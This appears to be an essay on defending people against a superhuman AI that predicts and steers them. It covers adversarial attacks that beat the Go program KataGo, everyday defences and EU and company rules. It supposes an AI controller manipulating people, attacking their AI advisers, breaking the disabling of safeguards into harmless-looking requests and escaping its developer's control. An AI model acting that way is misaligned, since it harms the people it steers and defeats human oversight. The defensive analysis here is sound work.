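Popper inferred from the limit on predictors that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. That inference doesn't cover a machine that keeps its discoveries to itself. His argument therefore gives people a defence only when they discover something before the controller does, and a controller that is smarter than people will often be first. It may not always be first, because there are far more possible ideas than any machine can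 examine, and people may have experience that it lacks.

Popper also allowed for the type of prediction that steering needs. He distinguished unconditional prophecies, such as "there will be a revolution", from conditional predictions, such as "if the price of bread doubles, people will riot", and thought that economists and others could test their theories with the conditional kind. The baker wants a conditional prediction too, of what the customer will do if he bakes at five to eight.

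Popper thought long-range prophecies were possible only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system meets these conditions, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses, but modern society does not. But a controller might be able to make one person's life meet them more closely, for example by keeping that person on an app that shows much the same things every day and crowds out other influences.

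### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

The best evidence for (a) comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

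In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they call an adversary, to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could check what the copy would do in any position, but it couldn't see the copy's internal settings. Here the weaker player practised on the stronger one, whereas in Dezfouli and colleagues' work a controller practised on a model of people.

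The first adversary learned to get KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind on points, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from ending games too early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against this patched version, they got a different attack, now known as the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often stays there until one move before the capture.

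The cyclic adversary won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search and 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won 41 of 50 games at a million visits and 36 of 50 at ten million, a setting at which KataGo can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More computing power helped KataGo but didn't remove the weakness. The adversary plays Go terribly by ordinary standards, and human amateurs beat it.

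People could also use the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, according to slides by Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since beaten several other top programs in the same way.

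Finding the method was much harder than using it. KataGo had been available since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness. Their search took the equivalent of 2,223 days, or about six years, of computing on one V100 graphics chip, which was 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. They also wrote several simple, odd strategies by hand, but none worked well against the patched version, because an adversary had to find something strange that KataGo also handled badly.

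The search also needed a copy of KataGo to practise on, and a hostile controller is unlikely to supply a copy of itself. Practising on a similar system might be enough. Without more training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine, who adapted the method better than the adversary did, also beat Leela Zero.

The adversary avoided KataGo's predictions, which supports (a), but it also steered KataGo into building the ring that the adversary would then capture. A much weaker player with a good model of one weakness could therefore steer a far stronger one, so Premise 3 applies in both directions, at least in Go.

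### What retraining repaired

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. The original attack gradually stopped working. By May 2023, it won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits of search. Even without search, the retrained program won 94.1% of its games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 chip-days, after which it used a slightly different version of the same trap to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

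*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stronger defences would last. KataGo's developers had kept training it on known traps, but a new cyclic attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds against new attackers, and it still lost 42% of games to the last attacker at the same number of visits. A program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, lost 78%.

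They also found a different "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched further.

Each trick stopped working soon after the developers learned of it. In the nine rounds of training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. But the cyclic type of attack survived at least 17 months of retraining. In the comments under *Beyond the Board*, a forum summary of the work, KataGo's developer explained that the rings of stones used in these attacks rarely appear when the program plays itself and can differ in an enormous number of ways, such as their size and whether the group inside is safe or doomed. An adversary probably finds and exploits one or two weak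 spots, leaving many others for later adversaries.

Developers have repaired other weaknesses more completely. Wang mentions a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, which used to confuse many Go programs but no longer wins consistently against the top ones. Gleave's slides describe a less successful repair, in a game where one simulated robot runs for a line and another tries to block it. An ordinary blocker won about half the time, and an adversarial blocker won 86% of the time. Retraining the runner cut that adversary's win rate to 11%, but a new adversary beat the retrained runner 88% of the time.

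People who want to escape a controller would face a harder task than the Go adversaries did. KataGo doesn't learn during a game, and its developers needed months of retraining to make it resist the original attack. A controller that updates after each failure could adapt much faster. The adversaries could also lose thousands of practice games and use up only computing time, whereas people may get only one attempt. Better tools for finding weaknesses could help people, but could also help a controller repair itself first. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such tool, MADRID, which doesn't need to train an adversary to find situations that a program handles badly.

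### What people give up

Most people can't run a six-year computer search for a new way to behave, so they would have to experiment. Many experiments fail, and old ways of doing things often last because they work. Someone who tries a new route to work each day will sometimes be late, and someone who tries a new way of storing their savings may lose them.

People would also lose the benefits of habit. For *How habitual is everyday life?* (2025), Rebar, Vincent and colleagues asked 105 people in the UK and Australia what they were doing, six times a day for a week. Habit triggered 65% of the behaviours and helped people carry out 88% of them smoothly. People also intended 76% of the behaviours, so at least 41% must have been both intended and triggered by habit (65 + 76 − 100). Giving up habits would mean giving up a lot of behaviour that people want.

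Habits also free people to think about other things. *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) describes two diary studies in which people reported every hour what they were doing and thinking. Their minds were often elsewhere when they were doing something they did almost every day in the same setting, but they tended to think about what they were doing when it was less familiar. A person who has to work out afresh how to make breakfast, travel to work and answer emails has less attention left to notice a controller.

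People may also be poor judges of whether they are acting in a new way. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied coffee drinking among 112 American students and helping behaviour among 809 adults. Habit explained behaviour at least as well as mood and other inner states did, but people underestimated its influence. Tiredness could make it even harder to act in new ways. Earlier research cited in *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* found that people act more from habit when their self-control is low, so a controller might have the most success in the evening, when people are more likely to be tired.

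The downside can be smaller than you'd expect from the 65% and 88% figures, because people can start something new and carry it out with old skills. When an official calls a journalist about a suspicious request for the first time, only the decision to call has to be new, because the official already knows how to use a phone and describe what happened.

Losing other people's trust may be a bigger drawback. Suppose the baker reserves a loaf for his customer each day, makes £1 if she buys it and loses £1.50 if she doesn't. If she turns up half the time, he loses 25p a day on average and will stop reserving it. Lenders, employers and friends make similar judgements, often with more at stake. A contract is largely a promise to be predictable in some respect, and people who want to resist a controller together also have to turn up when they said they would. They can limit the harm by staying predictable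 to each other and surprising only the controller, but this is difficult if the controller can read their messages.

### When a new behaviour pays for itself

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when these costs are worth paying. Let *c* be the cost of finding a new behaviour, *s* the harm it prevents each time someone uses it, and *n* the number of uses before the controller learns it. The net benefit is

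*sn* − *c*

If *c* is 20 and *s* is 2, the behaviour breaks even after 10 uses. It gains 40 if it lasts for 30 uses, and loses 14 if the controller learns it after 3. Failed attempts increase the number of uses needed. If only one new behaviour in four works, and *c* is spent on every attempt, finding one that works takes 80 on average, so it has to last for 40 uses to break even.

If the controller always learns a new approach in 3 uses, someone who keeps inventing replacements loses 14 each time. This supports (c), since constant novelty makes the person steadily worse off, but it assumes that each use prevents only a little harm. Suppose instead that someone faces a single decision in which they would lose 500 if steered, and a new approach has an even chance of preventing that. They give up 20 to save 250 on average, and the controller's learning speed hardly matters if the decision never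 comes up again. The attempt would be worthwhile even with a 5% chance of success.

So (c) is probably true of constant novelty, but people don't need that. It makes sense to keep the bakery habit but think carefully about a new approach before signing away a house or disabling a safeguard. A controller also tends to have the fewest earlier examples of these rare decisions.

The calculation changes when people share a discovery. Suppose 100 people use the same behaviour. If the controller has to learn it separately for each person, in 3 uses each, they prevent 600 in harm for a discovery that cost 20. If the controller combines what it learns from everyone, the behaviour may stop working after 3 uses in total, which prevent only 6. A shared defence therefore works very well against a slow or poorly informed controller but is nearly useless against one that watches everybody and updates quickly.

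Small variations on an old trick take less effort but may also work less well. In Go, the renewed cyclic attack took about half as much computing as the original and won about half as many games at 4,096 visits. If a variation halves both the effort in the model, to 10, and the saving per use, to 1, it still has to last for 10 uses to make up for the effort.

A controller could also make an important decision look like a series of trivial ones. It might ask an engineer to mute one alarm for an hour, then for a day, then to mute a second alarm because muting the first caused no trouble. Each request seems to put only 2 at risk, so resisting it doesn't seem worth 20, even though the last request leaves the safeguard disabled. The engineer has to judge the stakes by where the requests are leading, which is hard to see partway through.

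### Predictable invention and broad goals

People's new behaviour still follows some patterns. They copy friends, combine things they already know, or do the opposite of what they did last time. A controller could try to learn how people change, as the baker does if he notices that customers who get bored with coffee usually try tea first. Computer searches also produce similar results repeatedly. Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were variations on the cyclic attack, although some of the searches had started from an adversary that didn't use it.

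KataGo's record also weakens this objection. Its developers trained it on many examples of the pattern, but it still lost to new variations. A pattern helps a controller only if learning some cases prepares it for the others. But human amateurs easily learn the danger of a surrounded ring and recognise it in different forms. A controller that generalised as well would have much less trouble with variations, and premise 2 is about a machine that learns better than people.

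A broader goal can make novelty irrelevant. Suppose an app earns money for every hour someone spends on it. If a football fan suddenly starts watching videos about medieval bridges, the system that recommends videos has failed to predict the change, but the app still earns money while he watches. Similarly, if the baker only wants his customer to buy something, she can invent a new drink every morning without hurting his sales, as long as he can make it and she pays.

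A controller that only has to keep people busy may not need to watch what they do. In the contest between the simulated robots, Gleave and his colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The adversarial blocker's win rate fell from 86% to 1%, because its odd movements could no longer confuse the runner. But an ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 78%, because the runner could no longer see it to dodge it. Ignoring people protects a controller from their surprises but makes it worse at any task that depends on reacting to them. Novelty is therefore more useful against a controller that needs a particular signature than against one that only has to keep people busy.

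### Whether incoherence helps

Some people recommend incoherence as a defence against a superintelligence. They describe the work of persuasion using computer science notation for how work grows with the size of a problem. Persuading a group that shares one coherent set of beliefs would take a fixed amount of work, written O(1), because a few essays could convince everyone. If *n* people each thought differently, the work would be proportional to *n*, and if each also held *x* contradictory systems of belief, it would be proportional to *x* times *n*. Someone whose deepest beliefs changed with every mood would be nearly impossible to convert.

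Differences between people provide some protection, since an argument that convinces one person may fail on another. But work that grows in proportion to the number of people is not much of an obstacle for software that can hold a separate conversation with each of them. In the largest persuasion study, chatbots also shifted average opinion without knowing much about the people they talked to.

The case for contradictory beliefs is weaker, because a controller often needs to find only one belief that supports the intended action. It doesn't have to defeat every belief a person holds, as the case assumes. If someone believes both that rules are sacred and that rules are for fools, a controller can appeal to whichever is more useful. Suppose each system of belief has an independent 10% chance of containing a good enough reason to act. A person with one system then has a 10% chance of being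 open to persuasion, and a person with five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵).

Incoherent preferences can also be expensive. Suppose the customer prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay 10p to swap any drink for one she likes better. Starting with coffee, she pays to swap it for tea, then juice, then coffee again. She has lost 30p and has the drink she started with, and the baker can repeat the trick, which philosophers call a money pump.

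Changeable beliefs offer some defence against a controller that needs someone's loyalty for a year, because persuading them is little use if they change their mind within days. But the same person would find it hard to keep a promise or carry out a plan to resist. They are also no safer from a controller that needs only one signature and can ask again once their beliefs have changed.

Supporters of incoherence also argue that simple attacks can defeat a sophisticated system if its designers never thought of them, especially if it has had little contact with outside opponents. The Go results are good evidence for this, because KataGo had learned mostly from games against itself. But the cyclic attack came from a long search with a single aim, and to use it, Pelrine had to lead KataGo into building the ring and then surround it over many moves. A player whose aims changed with every mood would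 probably have abandoned the plan before the capture.

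## Other defences against being steered

Randomness and novelty both work by making the controller's predictions less accurate. A controller also needs information about the person, a way to reach them and something to gain, and it needs other people not to get in the way. People can interfere with any of these, and they did so long before computers existed. Part (b) of the reply, that people have no other protection, is therefore false.

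### Two lists of strategies

In *Diagonalization*, Habryka matched a defence to each step a controller must take. People can stop depending on inputs that the controller sets, which makes it harder to find a message that works. They can hide how they make decisions, which leaves the controller less to build a model from. Or they can act unpredictably, so the controller must run its model many more times to find out what they might do. He argued that these three cover every option in his own model of the problem, though it leaves out help from third parties.

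A commenter on the post listed five strategies: blinding (blocking what comes in from the adversary), privacy (blocking what goes out to it), disempowerment (denying it control over things that matter), vindictiveness (acting against its interests) and randomness. This longer list is more useful for testing (b), because disempowerment and vindictiveness don't depend on making the controller's model less accurate. A controller without power may predict someone perfectly but be unable to steer them, just as an astronomer can predict an eclipse but not change it. A controller that fears retaliation may know how to steer someone but decide not to.

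### Ignoring messages

Blinding, or ignoring some inputs, makes it harder for a controller to find one that works. Suppose a controller can set ten yes-or-no features of what a person sees. That gives it 1,024 combinations, and suppose each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of producing the intended action. The chance that at least one works is 64%. If the person ignores five of the features, only 32 combinations remain, and the chance falls to 3%. Ignoring half of the features therefore reduces the risk by far more than half, at least when effective combinations are rare.

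Courts use blinding when they withhold evidence that they fear would mislead a jury. But filtering information can also exclude the truth. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst during the Vietnam War, put enemy forces at about 600,000 and offered his colleagues a more cautious 500,000. By his account, a senior official told him that the research directorate couldn't use the figure because it wasn't official, and the agency eventually accepted the military's figure of 299,000. If Adams was right, a rule that should have protected the agency from unreliable numbers led it to reject a more accurate estimate.

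Another commenter on *Diagonalization* suggested a milder version, in which a person takes in suspect information but limits what it can affect. The bakery customer might use the sign "Only one left" to judge the baker's stock, but decide whether she wants a bun before she comes in. This takes self-discipline, and the baker can still influence that decision if he knows what she reads at breakfast. Blinding fails when the controller influences the information a person still trusts, as with the car salesman who also ran the inspection business.

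### A bidder with nothing to hide from her rivals

Some people are easy to predict but hard to steer. In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a painting is worth £100 to the bakery customer, and the highest rival bid is *r*. If *r* is below 100, a bid of £100 wins and leaves her with a gain of 100 − *r*. Bidding more would change nothing, and bidding less than *r* would lose her the painting. If *r* is above 100, she could win only by paying more than the painting is worth to her. So £100 is her best bid whatever her rivals do. They may know it in advance, but they can't use it to get the painting for less than £100. (A spiteful rival could still bid £99 to make her pay more.)

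The seller is in a different position, because a seller can set a reserve price, the lowest price at which the painting will sell. If the seller knows that she values it at £100, a reserve of £99 leaves her with a gain of £1. Now suppose that she is the only bidder and the seller thinks any value from 0 to £100 is equally likely. A reserve of *R* then brings in, on average,

*R*(1 − *R*/100)

This is highest when *R* is 50, which leaves her with a gain of £50. She bids £100 in both cases, and anyone who knows her value can predict that bid equally well in both. She loses the extra £49 because the seller knows her value and can also set the price.

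She could protect herself with a rule never to pay more than £60 for a painting. If the seller knows the rule and believes she will keep it, the best reserve is £60 and she gains £40. If the seller doubts her and sets £99, she has to refuse a painting worth £100 to her. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being able to bind oneself can strengthen one's bargaining position, and that a promise to refuse works only if the other side believes it.

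### Rules that make prediction harmless

A refusal to pay ransom works the same way. Suppose a kidnapper counts the effort and risk of a kidnapping as a loss of 5, and gains 50 if the family pays. The kidnapping is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 10%. The kidnapper would make an average profit of 20 from a family that decided by tossing a coin, but would lose 5 on a family that was certain to refuse. The better the kidnapper can predict that a family will refuse, the safer the family is, and deciding by coin toss would put it in danger.

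The rule against paying ransom is hard to keep once a kidnapper tests it, because the family then has a strong reason to make an exception. Removing the family's ability to pay helps. Italy, for example, passed a law in 1991 to freeze the assets of kidnap victims' families, although such a law also gives families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the police. Schelling's best example of a protective restriction is the secret ballot. Because voters can't prove how they voted, nobody can reliably buy their votes or punish them for their choice.

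In the baker's table of signs and moods, a refusal is safe if every cell reads "No bun", because no sign can then produce the action, however good the model. But if a rule reliably produces some other action, anyone who wants that action can exploit the rule. If people always leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, a controller that wants the building empty can set off the alarm. If a bank locks an account after three wrong passwords, anyone who knows a customer's username can lock the customer out. Even a refusal can help a controller that wants inaction, since an official who never acts on anonymous warnings is harder to trick into acting but also easy to keep idle.

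A controller can also get around a rule by relabelling what it wants, for example by calling a ransom a consultancy fee. A broad rule is harder to evade this way, but it rules out more things the person might want to do.

The commenter who listed five strategies added a sixth, which is close to the opposite of novelty. If an opponent can predict someone fully, erratic behaviour may be what the opponent wants. The commenter advised people in that position to do nothing where possible, keep to a fixed procedure and avoid unfamiliar situations, because a controller can get them to do only things they would be willing to do in some situation. The Go results fit this advice well. KataGo lost because its opponent led it into positions that it rarely met in training, and it would have been safer if it could have avoided them. Novelty can therefore be used to attack a weaker player as well as to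 protect one.

### How much a controller can learn from a little data

Privacy limits the first step, gathering information, but it is hard to protect because weak clues add up. Suppose one person in 100 has a trait, and a controller knows ten independent facts about someone, each twice as common among people with the trait as among people without it. The odds that the person has the trait start at 1 to 99. One fact alone would double the odds, raising the chance from 1% to only about 2%. All ten facts together double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 99, which is a 91% chance.

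In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers to predict traits that the volunteers had reported separately. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85% of the time. For one gay man and one straight man, the figure was 88%, though fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly about being gay. Language models have since made such inferences much cheaper. Robin Staab and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best model they tested could infer facts such as income and location from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

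Removing names doesn't prevent this kind of inference. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records.

A person can also keep quiet and still be exposed by friends who don't. Even if the customer pays in cash and never speaks to the baker, the baker may learn about her from a colleague who shops there. In 2019, James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell measured how much information Twitter posts contain about what a person will write next. The posts of eight or nine of the person's contacts contained about as much as the person's own earlier posts. This is an upper limit on what a predictor could achieve, like the 93% for people's movements, and it concerns words, which matter less to a controller than decisions do. But it suggests that a person's privacy depends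 partly on what their contacts disclose.

Privacy also protects people less against persuasion than against a controller that needs a specific fact, such as the most they would pay or a secret to use for blackmail. In the largest persuasion study, hiding personal facts from the chatbot would have removed very little of its effect. But when people withhold data, the baker can't have their coffee ready, a doctor can't spot a pattern, and a lender may refuse them a loan.

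### Taking away the controller's powers

Disempowerment limits what a controller can do. The commenter's everyday examples were refusing to share a bank account with an adversary, to put them in charge of a department, or to make an agreement that gives them the legal rights in return for an informal promise. Competition does much the same in a market, as when a second bakery reduces the first baker's power over his customer.

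Greater intelligence probably weakens this strategy the least of the five. A machine without access to a bank account can't empty it, no matter how well it knows the owner. But it may be able to persuade somebody who does have access, so the defence depends on whether the people who hold the power can resist persuasion. People also give up whatever the controller would have done for them, and they give up more as AI systems get more useful. They have to act early too, because a controller that already runs the payroll is hard to remove.

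Identifying the people to remove is also difficult. Suppose ten of an organisation's 10,000 employees are acting for a controller. An investigation that catches 90% of them but wrongly suspects 5% of everyone else would identify nine of the ten, along with about 500 innocent people. President Truman's loyalty programme of 1947 allowed officials to find a federal employee disloyal for "sympathetic association" with a suspect organisation, a standard that could catch many people who were not spies. A controller that wanted to weaken an organisation might start such a purge itself.

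### Threatening to hit back

Vindictiveness reduces what a controller can expect to gain from steering someone. If the controller gains 50 by steering a person and would lose 200 if punished, the threat of punishment deters it only if the chance of detection is above 25%. If a smarter controller can reduce that chance to 10%, the punishment has to exceed 500. The person also has to identify the right party and be willing to punish it even though doing so may hurt them too.

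The commenter classed President Nixon's "madman theory" mainly under this heading, with some randomness mixed in. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese leaders to believe he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons. He expected them to beg for peace within days, but the war outlasted his presidency. Threats may work even less well against a machine that steers people, since nobody knows what would count as a loss for it, but they make more sense against the company that runs it.

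### More than one signature

All of the strategies so far are for one person facing one controller. In the earlier example of the 20 officials, each with a 0.2 chance of agreeing to sign, the controller needed only one signature. Changing that rule changes the result enormously:

| Signatures required | Chance that the controller succeeds |
|---|---|
| Any one of the 20 | 99% |
| Any three of the 20 | 79% |
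| Three named officials | 0.8% |
| Any 11 of the 20 | 0.06% |

None of the officials has become less predictable or harder to persuade. The second row shows that needing several people adds little protection if the controller can seek out the most willing ones.

Approaching many officials also exposes the controller. Suppose one in ten of the officials who refuse also reports the approach. If the controller asks all 20, there is an 81% chance that at least one reports it. If officials share such reports, the organisation can react to the first clumsy attempt without waiting for one to succeed.

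Separate approval takes time and lets any single official hold up a good decision. It is worth requiring for disabling a safeguard, but not for routine purchases. Constant novelty was impractical partly because it applied to trivial decisions too. Organisations can choose which decisions need separate approval, provided that a controller can't disguise an important decision as a series of small ones.

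A delay before a decision takes effect is a simpler protection. More than half of a chatbot's effect on opinions can fade within a month, so a person whose opinion shifted by 13 points in a conversation might have a shift of only about 5 points a month later. Consumers in the European Union already get 14 days to change their minds about most online purchases. Delay protects people less against a controller that can talk to them every day. It is also dangerous in a real emergency, so confidence tricksters often invent emergencies to keep people from waiting.

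### When everyone asks the same adviser

The 0.8% chance for three named officials holds only if they decide independently. If all three ask the same AI system whether to sign, and always follow its advice, a controller with a 20% chance of steering that system has a 20% chance of getting all three signatures, which is 25 times higher. This shared dependence would not appear on the organisation chart, which would still show three separate approvals.

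Partial dependence does a lot of damage too. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. If ρ is 0.5, nine advisers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2. Adding more advisers barely helps at that point, and it would be better to find one who reads different newspapers.

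The independence of sources therefore matters more than their number. A second copy of the same chatbot adds no independent opinion, and even a different chatbot may share the first one's training data and mistakes. Outside checks must also be independent. The behavioural audit that George and colleagues proposed, for example, would do little good if the controller's own company supplied the auditor.

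### Whether an AI adviser would help

There is a good case for giving people AI advisers of their own. An adviser as fast as the AI that beat the expert debaters could check every claim before the person replied and point out what the other side had left out. It could also search months of messages, which nobody would remember, for patterns.

The adviser is also well placed to steer its user. It has to know a lot about the person, it chooses what they see, and they tend to believe it. A company that earns money from certain decisions has a reason to bias the advice, as the shopping chatbots did with sponsored products. So an adviser solves the problem only if people have more reason to trust it than to trust the controller.

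A controller could also attack the adviser instead of the person. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three sources of risk, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. An adviser on public sale may in one respect be an easier target than its user. A controller has no copy of the bakery customer to practise on, but it could subscribe to her adviser and try a million messages on it. The Go adversaries found KataGo's weakness in this way. A controller that found a weakness in a popular adviser could then exploit it against all of the adviser's users at once.

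An AI adviser would be less risky if it checked facts without recommending a decision, because an attacker would gain less by corrupting it. People could also use two advisers from companies with different interests, and consult a friend who uses neither. For a very important decision, the friend may be more useful than either system, despite knowing less, because the controller would have to deceive the friend separately.

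### The European ban on manipulation

Laws can restrict the companies that build and use a controller. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission has published guidelines on interpreting the ban, but they are not binding (Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, *Prohibited practices*).

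The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if several conditions are all met. Someone must sell, supply or use the AI system, and the system must use one of the banned kinds of technique. The technique must substantially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. This must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

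The words "or have that effect" matter for premise 3 because they extend the ban to systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone having asked them to, as the trust-game controller learned to build up trust and then exploit it. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour. A company can escape the ban if the manipulation was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The ban also protects people who know about a technique but can't resist it.

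However, most of the steering in the experiments would probably be legal. The algorithm RaCaS cost a typical participant about three cents, which is not significant harm. A chatbot that argues openly with accurate facts is persuading lawfully, even if it shifts opinions more than a world debating champion can. False claims don't necessarily make the persuasion illegal, because the guidelines exempt misleading statements that result from a generative model's errors if the provider has warned users about such errors. The chatbot with a hidden goal of steering people towards harmful purchases is much more likely to be illegal, but a court would still have to decide whether a few months of unwanted subscription fees count as significant harm.

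The ban is also hard to apply to small effects on many people. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling voters for political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm in the Act's sense. The ban might therefore not cover the chatbot that won an election by switching 5% of the voters it talked to, although other laws could apply.

A second part of Article 5 protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. The guidelines' examples include a toy that encourages children to try increasingly risky challenges, and a system that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. The second part does not cover other weaknesses, such as loneliness or grief, though the first part might.

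All of this works by giving companies and people, whom courts can fine, a reason to prevent their systems from manipulating anyone. A controller that had escaped from its owner would have no such reason. Deterrence also depends on detection, and people who have been steered skilfully may never complain.

### What Google and OpenAI have promised

AI companies also set their own limits. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, and the latest version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps it. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the level exploratory and gives no figure for how large a change counts as substantial. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company would have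 to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind (2026) tests for manipulation by measuring whether a model succeeds in changing people's beliefs or behaviour (efficacy) and how readily it uses manipulative tactics (propensity). The second measure is useful because a model's skill at manipulation may not indicate how often it attempts it.

Google's framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. A controller with aims of its own would fall under a separate section, on models that might undermine human control. The abilities covered there are stealth and awareness of their own situation, and they don't include skill in persuasion. Google also recommends only moderate security against theft for a highly manipulative model, partly because the harm would be slower and society can defend itself. That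 reasoning relies on defences like the second opinions and independent sources described above, though Google doesn't name any particular defence or test whether it works.

Google may also consider what rival models can already do. If another company's model is just as manipulative and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's adds less risk. This is reasonable for one release, but if every company reasons this way, the first careless release lowers the standard for all of them. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version is an improvement but still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

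By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three kinds of dangerous capability and no longer covers persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change and quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

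Manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI defines three levels of capability for each of the other risks there, but none for manipulation. It says that monitoring a model after release is often a better way to deal with manipulation than testing it beforehand. Monitoring can reveal things that a test would miss, such as hundreds of accounts running the same influence campaign. But it begins only once the public is using the model, and it may not distinguish a successful manipulation from an ordinary helpful conversation. Most participants in the purchasing experiment found the manipulative chatbots helpful, so user complaints would have revealed little of the manipulation.

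OpenAI also gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as examples of severe harm. Those thresholds are better suited to an explosion than to ten million conversations that each influence someone slightly.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to a critical level of hacking ability. Because hacking prompted the rewrite, the new version may not bring persuasion back. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which means that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI said that its current models do not fully live up to the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

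### Comparing the defences

Part (b) is false as stated, because several of these defences work without novelty, and some work better when people are predictable. But any defence that relies on a person's own judgement, such as deciding which messages to ignore, does get weaker as the controller gets smarter, so a weaker version of (b) is true. Defences that limit what the controller can physically or legally do hold up better, but someone has to maintain them, and the controller can try to persuade that person to remove them.

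| Defence | How it works | Main cost | Does a smarter controller weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring suspect messages | Leaves fewer inputs to search | Loses true information | Yes, by reaching trusted sources |
| Privacy | Leaves less to build a model from | Worse service, less trust | Yes, by inferring what people hide |
| Taking away powers | Removes the controller's moves | Loses the controller's help | Only a little, unless it can persuade whoever holds the powers |
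| Threat of retaliation | Makes steering less profitable | Punishment may hurt both sides | Yes, by avoiding detection |
| Randomisation | Hides which known action comes next | Worse choices on average | No, if the device is secure and the options are equally good |
| Novelty | Takes behaviour outside the model | Failed attempts, lost habits | Yes, by learning faster |
| Fixed refusals | Leave no input that works | Missed opportunities | Only a little, unless it can exploit the rule's wording |
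| Several independent approvals | Require many successes at once | Slow decisions | Partly, and severely if approvers share an adviser |
| Delay | Lets persuasion fade and others object | Slow response to emergencies | Partly, through repeated contact |
| AI advisers | Check claims at machine speed | Dependence on the adviser | Yes, by finding the adviser's weaknesses |
| Law and company limits | Give developers a reason to prevent manipulation | Compliance and monitoring | Yes, by hiding harm or escaping its developer's control |
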